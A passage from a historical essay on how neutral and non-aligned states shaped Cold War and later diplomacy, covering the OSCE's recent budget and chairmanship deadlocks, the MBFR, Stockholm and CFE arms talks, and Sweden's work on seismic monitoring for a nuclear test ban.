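The CSCE became the OSCE in 1995 and now has 57 participating states. Unlike the conferences of the 1970s, it has a permanent staff, field missions and election observers, so it needs a budget every year and a country to chair it. Both require consensus, so a government can now disrupt work already under way by blocking a budget, whereas blocking a text in 1975 delayed a conference.

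The OSCE had no approved budget from the end of 2021 until March 2026. The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* that it operated on monthly allotments based on the 2021 budget of just over 138 million euros, and that inflation reduced their value each year. Several states used their vetoes, beginning with Russia. In December 2025 the United States demanded cuts of more than 10 per cent and signalled that it might leave.

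The OSCE's participating states agreed on a budget on 19 March 2026, under Swiss chairmanship. Vindobona's *OSCE Ends Five-Year Budget Deadlock Under Swiss Leadership* (2026) reports cuts of about 15 million euros, or roughly 10 per cent, and the loss of more than 100 jobs. In late November the states agreed on a 2027 budget of 123 million euros, which, according to cash.ch's *OSZE-Staaten einigen sich auf Budget für 2027*, kept the savings and included a temporary pay freeze.

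The United States got most of what it wanted, whereas Malta in 1983 got little, even though both had the same formal right to object. The other governments could threaten to proceed without Malta, but the United States was able to threaten to act outside the OSCE.

Disputes over the chair have been harder to settle. At the December 2025 ministerial meeting in Vienna, Finland, then in the chair, failed to win agreement on Cyprus as chair for 2027, according to LB.ua's *Рада міністрів ОБСЄ у Відні завершилася без бюджету й рішень на 2027* (2025). Turkey, which does not recognise the Cypriot government, had blocked agreement (Kosovo Online's *OSCE 50 years after the Helsinki Act remains blocked due to violations*).

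Switzerland then proposed a package, much as the neutral and non-aligned group had done with disputed texts. Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Georgia and Norway would serve as chairs over several years, so that governments could accept a candidate they disliked in return for one they wanted. On 3 December 2026, the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, warned that "without a chair, the organization is paralyzed", according to Report's *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026). The ministers left Lugano the next day without an agreement. Austria offered to take the chair in 2028 and 2029, as WAM's *Austria offers to chair OSCE as leadership talks stall* (2026) reported, but this left no chair for 2027 with less than four weeks of the Swiss term remaining.

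## Did hosting give neutral states a say over armies and troop limits?

Austria hosted the talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) in Vienna but had no seat in them, so it could not hold up an agreement. In the CSCE, which ran during the same years, Malta could hold up a text even after 34 other governments had accepted it. MBFR was one of several negotiations between 1973 and 1990 on conventional forces, meaning soldiers, tanks, artillery and aircraft rather than nuclear weapons. The four compared in the table all took place in neutral cities, but the neutral states took part in only two.

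| Negotiation | City | Who negotiated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBFR, 1973–89 | Vienna | Members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact | No treaty |
| Confidence-building measures of the Final Act, 1973–75 | Geneva | All 35 CSCE states | Advance notice of large manoeuvres |
| Stockholm conference, 1984–86 | Stockholm | All 35 CSCE states | Notice of smaller manoeuvres, compulsory observers, on-site inspection |
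| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), 1989–90 | Vienna | The 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact | A treaty with ceilings on heavy weapons |

### Fifteen years of MBFR

NATO had been interested in talks on troop cuts since the late 1960s. At the Moscow summit of May 1972, the Soviet Union agreed to hold them and the United States agreed to join the CSCE. Fry describes both as reluctant. The troop talks opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973.

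The talks lasted more than fifteen years. Jonas Kaiser, in his chapter of Hechenblaikner and Brait's volume, describes them as hopelessly muddled by the beginning of 1989. One serious obstacle was that the two alliances could not agree on the exchange of official figures for their troops and heavy weapons. Without agreed figures, they could disagree about how large a cut a common ceiling required. Suppose both accept a limit of 900,000 soldiers. If the East declares that it has 800,000, it need not send anyone home, but if the West counts 950,000 Eastern soldiers, it will expect a cut of 50,000.

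Kaiser also points to the long Soviet resistance to disarmament. Austria could do nothing about either problem by hosting well, and the alliances had given it no other role.

### What the neutrals wanted, and what they feared

The neutral and non-aligned states cared about troop levels as much as the allies did, since a war in Central Europe could easily have reached them. Fry writes that because they had no place in MBFR, their first concern at the CSCE was that it should deal adequately with security. Sweden pressed this point early, together with Norway, the Netherlands and Romania. According to the historian Aryo Makko in Peter and Wentker's collection, they argued that the conference could not ignore military questions just because the alliances were discussing them elsewhere. Axel Edelstam, the head of the Swedish delegation, chaired the subcommittee on military matters at the preparatory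 talks near Helsinki.

The neutral states all wanted warning of large manoeuvres, so confidence-building measures suited them, but cuts to their own forces did not. Kai Habel, writing on the N+N group in Hechenblaikner and Brait's volume, explains that these governments saw their forces as purely defensive. They believed that reducing them would make nobody safer and could weaken neutrality itself, which depended on a country's ability to defend its territory.

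Switzerland, Sweden, Finland and Austria depended heavily on reservists, which gave them a further reason for caution. Switzerland was the clearest case, with a militia that kept few soldiers on duty in peacetime and would call up a large force of reservists in a crisis. Foreign inspectors who watched such a mobilisation could learn where the units assembled, where they kept their equipment and how many days they needed. A NATO or Soviet division that stood ready all year had less of this information to hide. The neutrals therefore had an interest in rules that opened the great powers' exercises to observers without exposing too much of their own preparations.

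### The modest rules of 1975

Under the Final Act, a government had to announce any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops 21 days in advance. It could also announce smaller ones and invite foreign observers, but did not have to. In the Soviet Union the rules applied only to a strip 250 kilometres deep along its European borders.

Even these duties caused trouble. Kaiser reports that governments announced manoeuvres late, invited no observers, or repeatedly turned down invitations without explanation. An Austrian journalist, Andreas Unterberger, accused the Soviet Union of giving observers faulty binoculars. Western practice could also be unhelpful. West Germany accepted as observers only people already accredited at embassies there. The rules allowed this, but the Polish embassy had no military department, and in 1986 Poland complained that for many years it had been unable to send anyone.

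Sweden wanted to tighten the rules from the start. Its aim, set out in a memorandum of December 1976, was to specify what an announcement had to contain and what observers would be allowed to see. In October 1977 the Swedish diplomat Stellan Arvidsson presented a proposal, based on a Swedish draft, at the Belgrade meeting on behalf of seven states outside the alliances. He called the existing measures extremely modest in substance. The meeting ended without any new military commitments.

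During the same weeks, a Soviet diplomat in Stockholm raised the idea of a separate disarmament conference. The Swedish government officially declined, saying it wanted to concentrate on the Belgrade meeting. But Makko found an internal paper in which Swedish officials accepted the idea in principle and regarded Stockholm as the natural place to hold it. Six years later, at the Madrid meeting, the CSCE states decided to hold a disarmament conference in Stockholm.

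### Stockholm, 1984–86

The Stockholm conference opened on 17 January 1984, and a week later the NATO states proposed a package of six measures. For the next year and a half the two blocs argued about what the conference was for. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted mainly declarations, such as promises not to use force, while NATO wanted specific commitments that other states could verify.

According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), serious work began only when the delegates formed working groups at the end of 1985, and the Geneva summit between Reagan and Gorbachev gave it political impetus. A substantial agreement came within reach in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated it would accept inspections on its own territory, which it had previously treated as legalised espionage. The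 conference had to end on 19 September, so the delegates stopped the clock that evening and finished on the 22nd. *Accord at Stockholm*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the result as the first arms control agreement since SALT II.

| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which notice is compulsory | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
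| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Voluntary | Compulsory from 17,000 troops |
| Yearly forecast | None | By 15 November for the following year |
| Very large exercises | No special rule | Above 40,000 troops, only if forecast a year ahead; above 75,000, two years ahead |
| On-site inspection | None | On request, up to three a year in each country |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from the European borders | Everything west of the Urals |

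The thresholds for parachute drops and landings from the sea were much lower, at 3,000 troops for notice and 5,000 for observers. Like the Final Act, the document was politically binding but not a treaty.

### One exercise under both sets of rules

Suppose a government plans an exercise for 15,000 soldiers, organised as a division, to begin on 1 June 1988. Under the Final Act it need not tell anyone, because notice is expected only for exercises of more than 25,000. A neighbour can ask about the exercise but has no right to advance notice, an invitation or a visit.

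The Stockholm rules require much more. The government must include the exercise in the forecast that it sends to the other 34 states by 15 November 1987. By 20 April 1988 it must also give them written notice, with the dates, the area, the number of troops and tanks, and the purpose of each phase. It does not have to invite observers, since 15,000 is below the threshold of 17,000. (One online copy of the text has 7,000 here, which must be a misprint, because observers would then be compulsory for exercises too small to announce.)

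If a neighbour suspects that 20,000 soldiers are taking part, enough to make observers compulsory, it can demand an inspection under the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). The host government must reply within 24 hours and let up to four inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors have 48 hours in the area, on the ground, in the air or both, and their government sends its report to all the participating states. The host may dispute the reasons for the request, but it may not delay the inspection because of the dispute. It may refuse only if it has already accepted three inspections that year, or one from the same country.

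Several limits on these duties would have suited armies that relied on mobilisation. Inspectors could not enter military installations or other restricted sites, although governments had to keep such areas as small as possible. If a government called out its troops without warning them, it had to notify the other governments when the exercise began rather than 42 days ahead, and had to invite observers only if the exercise lasted more than 72 hours. This exemption, which also applied to the Soviet Union, allowed neutral states to test a surprise call-up.

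The limit of three inspections a year left a loophole, because friendly governments could use up the quota by inspecting each other. In a statement annexed to the document, the participants recalled that every state had the right to join an alliance and "the right of neutrality", and promised not to use these rights to get around the inspection system. The promise probably concerned the alliances most, because a neutral state had no allies to fill its quota.

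Governments followed the Stockholm rules much better than those of 1975, and Kaiser finds no major violations. German observers complained mildly about "Feuerdorn", a manoeuvre held by neutral Switzerland in November 1988. They reported that they had spent 13 hours observing and 36 on transport and the rest of the programme, but they did not consider this serious because the Swiss had largely followed the rules.

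Sweden had a say in these rules because it was a CSCE state, not because it was the host. It had the same right to object in the negotiations as Finland, Malta or any other CSCE state. As host, its prime minister, Olof Palme, addressed the opening session, and its government was to send the finished text to the United Nations. The neutrals' presence was not enough to produce an agreement, since they had taken part in the talks for two and a half years before the Soviet Union changed its position on inspection.

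### Should the neutrals join talks on cuts?

The Madrid mandate had included disarmament as a later aim, and the CSCE states took up the question at the Vienna follow-up meeting that opened in November 1986. The neutral and non-aligned states had to decide whether to join talks on reductions. They might have to reduce their own forces if they did, but otherwise the alliances would settle the military balance around them without consulting them. Habel shows that this choice badly divided the group.

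Sweden, Finland and Yugoslavia wanted all 35 states to negotiate, and Cyprus and Malta supported them. The Finns saw a unique chance to discuss military security on an equal footing with the alliances. In November 1986 the Yugoslavs warned their partners in a working paper that they could face a "fait accompli" if they did not prepare a common position in time.

Switzerland was firmly opposed. Swiss diplomats wanted to protect their own army, but they also made two arguments about the CSCE as a whole. First, the neutrals were not major military powers and had different security interests, so they would lose influence in a conference that dealt mainly with armies. Second, such a conference might neglect economic and humanitarian questions, leaving governments fewer subjects on which to trade concessions. Liechtenstein leaned towards the Swiss view but did not state it firmly.

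Austria looked for a position between the two. Its foreign ministry considered an arrangement of "concentric circles", in which the alliances would negotiate the cuts, the neutrals could attend as observers, and all 35 states would continue to discuss confidence-building measures. The Austrians did not put this forward at first because they wanted to see what the blocs would propose and keep the option of mediating.

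In March 1987 Sweden circulated a draft that would have brought the neutrals into the disarmament talks. The Swiss replied that the draft left out the points that mattered to them and included others they could not accept. In a report that spring, the Swiss complained of three months of "interminable discussions" that had soured relations within the group.

The United States wanted talks between the 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, while France wanted all 35 states to take part. Matthias Peter, in another chapter of Hechenblaikner and Brait's volume, writes that Washington categorically refused to give the non-aligned states a say in military matters. France had left NATO's integrated military command in 1966 and did not want to negotiate as a member of a bloc, and it would have been less isolated with the neutrals present. The Warsaw Pact states at first suggested that they favoured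 35 participants, but gradually made it clear that they would accept 23.

Switzerland was therefore alone in its own group but close to both superpowers. When ministers of the N+N states met in Limassol in May 1987, Sweden, Yugoslavia and Cyprus called for a common position. The Swiss answered that the group was "neither a bloc nor an alliance" and had no obligation to adopt one. But they shifted on the substance, now proposing that the 23 negotiate separately but remain linked to the CSCE, so that the neutrals would receive information and could comment. This was close to what Austria had originally considered. Yet when officials from the four neutral states discussed the idea in Bern later that month, Austria and Finland preferred to wait for the alliances, while the Swiss argued that waiting would be a mistake.

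NATO's foreign ministers decided at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 June 1987 that the 23 would negotiate within the CSCE framework but independently, and that no other CSCE state would have a right to object. The N+N group did not put its own version in writing until March 1988. It provided for at least two meetings in each round of talks at which the 23 would exchange views and information with the other twelve states.

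French President François Mitterrand briefly reopened the dispute in November 1988 by again calling for a conference of all 35 CSCE states, but gave way after largely cosmetic changes. In the concluding document of January 1989, the CSCE states agreed to the meetings the neutrals had asked for and promised to respect the security interests of every participant.

This was nominally a compromise between Sweden and Switzerland. The Swiss kept their army out of the negotiations, and the Swedes, Finns and Yugoslavs could ask questions and make comments. But the alliances had already decided who would negotiate, and Habel concludes that the divided group could never challenge them. A united group might have strengthened France's case, but it probably could not have forced the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate with neutrals.

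### The same city with the opposite result

In March 1989, a month after the MBFR talks ended, two new negotiations opened in Vienna's Hofburg. In one, all 35 CSCE states worked on further confidence-building measures. In the other, the 23 alliance members discussed conventional forces between the Atlantic and the Urals. The two groups met in separate rooms, but the governments held the talks in the same building at the same time to show that both belonged to the CSCE.

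Twenty-two states signed the CFE treaty in November 1990, one fewer than had begun the talks about twenty months earlier, because East Germany had joined West Germany that October. The treaty set ceilings on battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland accepted no ceilings under it, so they gained from smaller arsenals around them without giving up their own weapons. Exclusion was a fairly comfortable outcome for Switzerland, which had been very worried about cuts.

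The MBFR and CFE talks were both held in Vienna, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated without the neutral states each time. The MBFR talks failed to produce an agreement in fifteen years, while the CFE talks produced a treaty in less than two. These shared conditions, a neutral host and no neutral negotiators, therefore cannot explain the different outcomes.

Kaiser attributes the change chiefly to Soviet policy under Gorbachev, who needed the armed forces' money and resources for his economic reforms. Western governments also had a new reason to hurry. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to scrap their land-based intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which made the Warsaw Pact's advantage in conventional forces, about two to one by one American estimate, look more dangerous. The design of the talks probably helped too, because CFE limited weapons, whereas MBFR had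 been largely about soldiers, and inspectors can count tanks more easily than people.

The comparison of the two Vienna negotiations shows that meeting there was not enough to produce a treaty. It does not show that the alliances could have done equally well in Brussels or Warsaw, because they never tried to negotiate troop cuts in one of their own capitals.

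## What did neutral and non-aligned states contribute to checking a nuclear test ban?

Sweden gained influence on nuclear testing through its scientists, whereas Austria hosted the troop talks but had no influence on their terms. From 1976 to 1996, Swedes chaired the international group that worked out how to detect underground nuclear explosions. The monitoring system that now operates from Vienna still uses much of the group's design.

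The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in August 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They went on testing underground, where they could not agree how to check a ban. Other countries can collect the radioactive debris from an explosion in the air, but a deep underground explosion can trap its debris in the rock, leaving outsiders little to detect except seismic waves.

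### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Thousands of earthquakes every year are as strong as a small nuclear test. A monitoring system has to detect each event, locate it and help governments decide what caused it.

An explosion pushes on the surrounding rock in all directions. According to the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), this often produces strong, fairly simple P waves, the compression waves that travel through the earth's interior and arrive first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, usually over a larger area and for longer.

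Seismologists can distinguish earthquakes from explosions in several ways. An event 50 kilometres down must be an earthquake, because nobody can drill that deep. An earthquake usually sends out much stronger waves along the earth's surface than an explosion with equally strong P waves. An explosion pushes the ground away from itself at every station, whereas an earthquake pushes at some stations and pulls at others. All these signs are harder to read in small events, because the weaker waves disappear in the background noise. A government could make detection harder still by exploding a device in a large cavity, which muffles the signal.

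### From magnitude to yield

Estimating the size of an explosion is a separate problem. Seismologists measure the P waves and express their strength as a magnitude, on a scale where one extra unit means waves ten times as large. They then use a formula to work out the yield, the energy released, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT):

magnitude = a + b × log10(yield in kilotons)

The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The constant b is how much the magnitude rises when the yield grows tenfold. Seismologists find both constants from tests whose yields they know.

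The constants vary by test site. The National Academies give a = 3.87 and b = 0.86 for the American site in Nevada. A 1992 report from the US Air Force's Phillips Laboratory gives a = 4.48 and b = 0.79 for Shagan River, part of the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.87 + 0.86 × 2.18, or 5.74, in Nevada and 4.48 + 0.79 × 2.18, or 6.20, at Shagan River.

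| Yield | Magnitude in Nevada | Magnitude at Shagan River | Yield that the Nevada formula gives for the Shagan River explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.87 | 4.48 | about 5 kilotons |
| 10 kilotons | 4.73 | 5.27 | about 42 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 5.74 | 6.20 | about 510 kilotons |

Evernden and Marsh (1987) attribute the difference to variations in the earth's crust and upper mantle. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the P waves than the older, colder rock under Semipalatinsk. With other published constants, the last figure in the table falls to about 470 kilotons, still more than three times the true yield.

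This became a political problem after the superpowers signed the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. An analyst who used the Nevada constants would have concluded that a legal Soviet test had far exceeded the limit. American officials did correct for the geology, but many seismologists thought the correction too small. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. Seismologists who used surface waves, which the deep rock affects less, had estimated the seven largest Soviet tests of 1976–82 at close to 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, also found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

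Neutral scientists could do little to settle this dispute, because only the superpowers knew the yields and the geology of their own sites. In 1988 American and Soviet teams each measured one explosion at the other's test site. But a complete ban would make the exact yield much less important, because governments would mainly need to know whether an explosion had taken place. Stations in other countries could help detect one.

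### The experts' conference of 1958

No neutral state took part when experts met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 to study how to detect violations of a test ban. The experts came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on one side and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania on the other.

They knew very little about underground explosions. The United States had carried out the first fully contained one, Rainier, the previous September. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away. After seismologists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a record from Alaska. That detection was also doubtful, because the Alaskan record showed many signals of similar strength on the same day.

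The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic sensors. The experts thought such a network could identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the remaining 10 per cent, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 earthquakes a year and the American side at 100.

Kai-Henrik Barth, a historian of science, finds that American and Soviet scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and the interpretation of data. The disagreement widened in January 1959, when the United States presented measurements from new tests and said the conference had been too optimistic. The Soviet delegation refused to reopen the matter, and nobody built the network. Experts from the two blocs could not separate the technical questions from the politics, because the number of tremors that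 might have been explosions determined how many foreign inspectors the Soviet Union would have to admit.

### The memorandum of April 1962

Eight states outside the two alliances gained seats on a new eighteen-nation disarmament committee, which opened in Geneva in March 1962. They were neutral Sweden and seven countries that the committee treated as non-aligned: Brazil, Burma, Egypt (then the United Arab Republic), Ethiopia, India, Mexico and Nigeria. The term was used loosely, since Brazil and Mexico had a defence treaty with the United States.

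The talks on a test ban had reached a deadlock. The United States and Britain wanted compulsory inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union considered inspections a cover for spying and wanted each country to rely on its own instruments. On 16 April the eight put forward a joint memorandum with three main elements:

- Existing national observation posts would form the basis of the monitoring network, with new posts if necessary.
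- An international commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would collect and analyse the data and report suspicious events.
- A government would have to give the commission the facts it needed to judge a suspicious event, and could invite it to visit the site.

The memorandum's last element left unclear whether a government had to invite inspectors, which avoided the main dispute. The Soviet Union accepted the memorandum as a basis for negotiation and read the invitation as voluntary. The United States and Britain accepted it as one basis among others and said that inspections had to be compulsory. Like the neutral diplomats at Belgrade in 1977, the eight states had found wording that brought both sides back to negotiations but did not resolve their disagreement.

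Over the following winter, the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year and the United States lowered its demand to seven. The two sides then gave up on banning underground tests and signed the partial ban of 1963. The memorandum had failed as mediation, but its idea that an international body could collect data from national stations and share the results with everyone later proved useful.

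### Sweden's "detection club"

Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, proposed in 1965 that countries exchange seismic data voluntarily without waiting for a treaty. Diplomats called the idea a "detection club". It would have helped smaller states in particular. The nuclear powers had most of the good data, so other governments could not judge American or Soviet claims about what was detectable.

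Sweden then built up its own expertise. In 1969 its defence research institute opened a seismic array, a group of seismometers set out in a pattern, at Hagfors in the west of the country. By combining the seismometers' records, analysts can reduce random noise and estimate the direction a weak signal came from. The institute had earlier studied how Sweden might build nuclear weapons, so its scientists knew about the weapons as well as how to detect tests.

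The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the Swedish parliament founded in 1966, brought together seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers. According to Console's summary of their 1969 study, explosions of ten kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere, and those of one to ten kilotons were detectable in most regions. Smaller explosions were difficult to detect, especially if muffled. The seismologists envisaged a world network of 50 to 100 good stations.

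These studies did not produce a monitoring system. Scientists met occasionally in Geneva to present national papers. After the last such meeting, in July 1973, two young researchers from the Swedish institute, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that only a permanent group with a political mandate would achieve anything. In 1977 they published a textbook that the National Academies still cited twenty years later for the standard way of estimating yields.

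### The Group of Scientific Experts

Sweden submitted two papers in March 1976, and on 22 July the Geneva committee set up the Group of Scientific Experts. The group was to specify a network of stations, the communications between them and the centres that would process their data. It had no authority to negotiate a treaty or decide whether anyone had tested a weapon.

Console, an Italian member, lists Romania as the only Warsaw Pact state at the first session, in August 1976. Soviet and other East European scientists soon joined. States outside the committee could take part by invitation, and neutral Finland did so from the beginning. The first chairman was a Swede, Ulf Ericsson. After he died in 1982, the group unanimously elected Dahlman, who chaired it until 1996.

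The group adopted its reports by consensus, as the CSCE did, and divided the work between the blocs. The Conference on Disarmament (1986), as the Geneva committee was by then called, lists a Canadian and an East German as leaders of the study of stations, a West German and a Czechoslovak for routine data, and a Norwegian and a Bulgarian for the exchange of full recordings.

The group still had political disputes. In March 1986 some delegations said that its work was "organically linked" with progress towards a treaty, while others replied that this lay outside its technical responsibilities. The second view suited governments that wanted research without a ban, but it also allowed the scientists to keep working while there were no treaty negotiations. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had negotiated on a complete ban from 1977 to 1980, without the neutral states, and had agreed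 that a treaty should include an international exchange of seismic data.

### Three trials and what failed

| | 1984 | 1991 | From January 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations | 75 in 37 countries | 60 in 34 countries | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary in 49 countries by August 1996 |
| Data | Measurements of each signal | Measurements and recordings of the waves | Continuous recordings from the primary stations, others on request |
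| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Arlington, near Washington |
| Main weakness | About a quarter of the data reached no centre | The centres produced different lists of events | Fewer primary stations than the 58 planned |

The 1984 trial ran from 15 October to 14 December. Analysts at each station measured when a signal arrived and how strong it was, often by hand from paper records. They sent the figures over the network that weather services use to exchange observations. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) describes the results in detail.

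The network worked well in Europe and North America but poorly elsewhere. At least one centre received 89 per cent of the data from northern stations but only 44 per cent from southern ones. Colombia's station got through for less than one day out of 49. The organisers had planned a fourth centre in Lima but ran out of time, and the lines to Peru were too slow to carry the data. About 30 per cent of the messages were duplicates, and one arrived 24 times. Some analysts also could not always tell small local earthquakes from quarry blasts.

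Other problems had simple remedies. When Egypt could not get a message to Washington directly, the centre in Moscow passed it on. Iran, which had no diplomatic relations with the United States, sent its data to Stockholm by telex. The stated reason for using telex was that there was no time to arrange a link to the weather network, so Iran's case is weak evidence that it needed a neutral recipient.

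For 42 days in 1991 the group tested a more ambitious system, in which most stations also supplied recordings of the waves themselves. Communications had improved greatly, but the Conference on Disarmament (1991) reports that about a fifth of the 65,000 signal detections came in late. The centres could match fewer than half of all the detections to an event. About half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, while Africa and South America had few.

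All four centres agreed on only about 40 per cent of the events in their final bulletins, which was the most awkward result. In principle, a centre in Stockholm gave other governments a list that came from neither superpower, but governments could still argue about which of the four lists was right. This is probably one reason the group tried a single centre next.

That American centre, in Arlington, had scientists from many countries on its staff. It ran from 1 January 1995 with only minor interruptions, according to the Conference on Disarmament. The table's station count comes from the Conference on Disarmament (1996), and the plan for 58 primary stations comes from Console.

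Sweden shared this work with other countries. Norway, a NATO member, provided the scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal, and had a large seismic array that the United States had helped pay for. An Australian coordinated the first trial and a Canadian the second. Sweden supplied the initiative, the chairman and one of the data centres, and its stations delivered data on every day of the main 1984 trial.

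### The six-nation offer

While the scientists were trying out data links, six governments tried to get the superpowers to stop nuclear testing. In May 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania called for a halt to the arms race. The six governments included one neutral state and several non-aligned ones, as well as Greece, a NATO member. In October 1985, shortly before the Geneva summit, the six asked Reagan and Gorbachev to suspend nuclear tests for a year and offered to help monitor the suspension.

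They made the offer more specific in Ixtapa, Mexico, in August 1986. Their experts would work with American and Soviet scientists to help monitor the test sites in Nevada, Kazakhstan and the Soviet Arctic. Stations elsewhere in the two countries would monitor for explosions outside the known sites.

The Soviet Union, which had stopped testing in August 1985, welcomed the six nations' offer to monitor a halt. The American government rejected it and continued to test. The Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, so the six never had a joint halt to monitor. In July 1986, a private American organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, did install seismic stations near Semipalatinsk under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The stations undermined the claim that Moscow would never admit foreign instruments, but they required only Soviet consent, whereas the six-nation plan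 required the consent of both governments.

### What went into the treaty

Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in January 1994. The scientists had a trial network to show the negotiators, and the following year they recommended sites for its auxiliary stations. NORSAR (1996), the Norwegian seismic institute, judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies in the planned system and credited this largely to the scientists' work. The other three detect radioactive particles and gases, sound waves in the sea, and very low-frequency sound in the air.

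*Cheaters beware* (Dahlman, Mackby and colleagues, 2002) describes a system of 321 stations. The treaty assigns 170 of these to seismology, 50 primary and 120 auxiliary. By coincidence, Britain had also proposed up to 170 posts in 1958.

The treaty adopted the group's basic structure. Stations send data to an international centre, which lists the events and shares the data with all members, while national centres do their own analysis. The centre in Arlington transferred its software to Vienna in stages until early 2002. People also moved to Vienna, where Dahlman led the working group on verification from 1996 to 2006, according to CTBTO's *New book on CTBT*.

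The treaty also lets governments decide whether an event was a nuclear test. In 1991 the scientists acknowledged that they had not yet dealt with identification. By keeping to detection and data, they avoided having a Swedish chairman accuse a nuclear power of cheating. This approach was more cautious than the 1962 memorandum, under which scientists themselves would have reported on suspicious events.

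The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is much firmer on inspections than the 1962 memorandum by eight neutral and non-aligned states, which left it vague whether a country had to accept one. Once the treaty is in force, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council can approve an inspection, and the country concerned may not refuse. Governments accepted a clear rule on this only after the Cold War.

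The system's headquarters are in Vienna, in the complex Austria had built for the IAEA and other organisations. The treaty's preparatory commission, the CTBTO, has been based there since 1996 (CTBTO, 2026). It operates the stations and the data centre, although the treaty has not entered into force.

### Was verification a pretext?

Governments that wanted to go on testing had an obvious reason to call a ban unverifiable. If that was their real motive, Sweden's effort to improve seismology could not have changed their minds.

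American policy in the 1980s offers good evidence that resistance to a test ban was not only about verification. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that the renegotiation of existing test limits from 1982 to 1990 showed how people could misuse technical arguments to keep nuclear testing going. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist who argued that remote monitoring worked, told Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* that he met resistance from very conservative officials, particularly at the Pentagon's research agency. The Reagan administration also said openly that the United States needed tests for as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence, an argument that even perfect monitoring would not have answered.

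The timing of the treaty also suggests that politics mattered more than advances in seismology. In 1991 the experimental system still missed deadlines and produced conflicting lists of seismic events. Russia and the United States nevertheless stopped testing over the next year or so, and both were negotiating a ban by 1994. The Cold War had ended, and they had less use for new warheads. Seismology had improved over those three years, but not nearly enough to explain the change.

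Verification was still a real difficulty in earlier decades. In 1958 the experts had data from only one contained underground test. For most of the Cold War the Soviet Union refused the inspections that could have cleared up doubtful events, and very small or muffled explosions remain hard to detect. A government that found these concerns convenient could also hold them sincerely.

The scientists' work therefore mattered mostly after the politics had changed. Negotiators finished the treaty in less than three years, partly because they did not have to invent a monitoring system first. Brazil and Norway have since proposed a similar group of experts on nuclear disarmament. According to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, they stress that such work is neither a substitute nor a prerequisite for disarmament, so governments have no excuse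 to wait for it before disarming.

The last obstacle came partly from non-aligned states. In August 1996 India, which had helped write the 1962 memorandum and was one of the six governments of the 1980s, blocked the finished text in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. India objected that the nuclear powers had accepted no timetable for disarmament and that the treaty could not enter into force without Indian ratification. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by a vote. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. India has not signed. Egypt, which also helped write the 1962 memorandum, has signed but not ratified, as have the United States and China. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* (2009) attributes the delay to political and institutional obstacles.

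## How impartial were the neutral hosts?

Host governments could not prove their good faith as Sweden's seismologists could, by publishing measurements for others to check. Critics accused hosts of three failings. Some said a host's policy leaned towards one superpower. Others said foreign intelligence services had penetrated the host, so delegates could not count on privacy even if the government meant well. The mildest charge was that hosts used the role to pursue their own interests. A government could be guilty of one charge and innocent of the others, and the four European neutrals had very different records.

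### Finland and "Finlandization"

Western critics accused Finland of leaning towards Moscow so often that they coined the term "Finlandization", a contested label for a small state that keeps its independence by deferring to a powerful neighbour. The historian Walter Laqueur, who used the term himself, traced the idea to the Austrian foreign minister Karl Gruber, who warned his government in 1953 not to follow Finland's example, though he did not use the word.

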